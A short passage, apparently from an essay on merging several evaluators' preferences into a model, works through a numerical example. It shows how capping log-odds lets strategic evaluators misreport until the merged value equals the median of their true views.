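Capping log-odds instead of lengths would limit influence over outputs directly, though the engineer would have to run every copy on a shared set of requests. Suppose the cap is ±10, the three evaluators' true log-odds for giving the output are −1, −1 and +3, and each wants the merged value to be as close as possible to their own. If they are honest, the average is +1/3 and the model gives the output 58% of the time. If they know one another's reports, evaluator 3 reports +10, and the other two can answer with −6.5 each. The average is then −1, which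 is what evaluators 1 and 2 want, and evaluator 3 can't go higher. At any other average, at least one evaluator would gain by changing their report. The model now gives the output 27% of the time, and the merged value is the median of the three true ones, so the greater strength of evaluator 3's preference no longer affects it.
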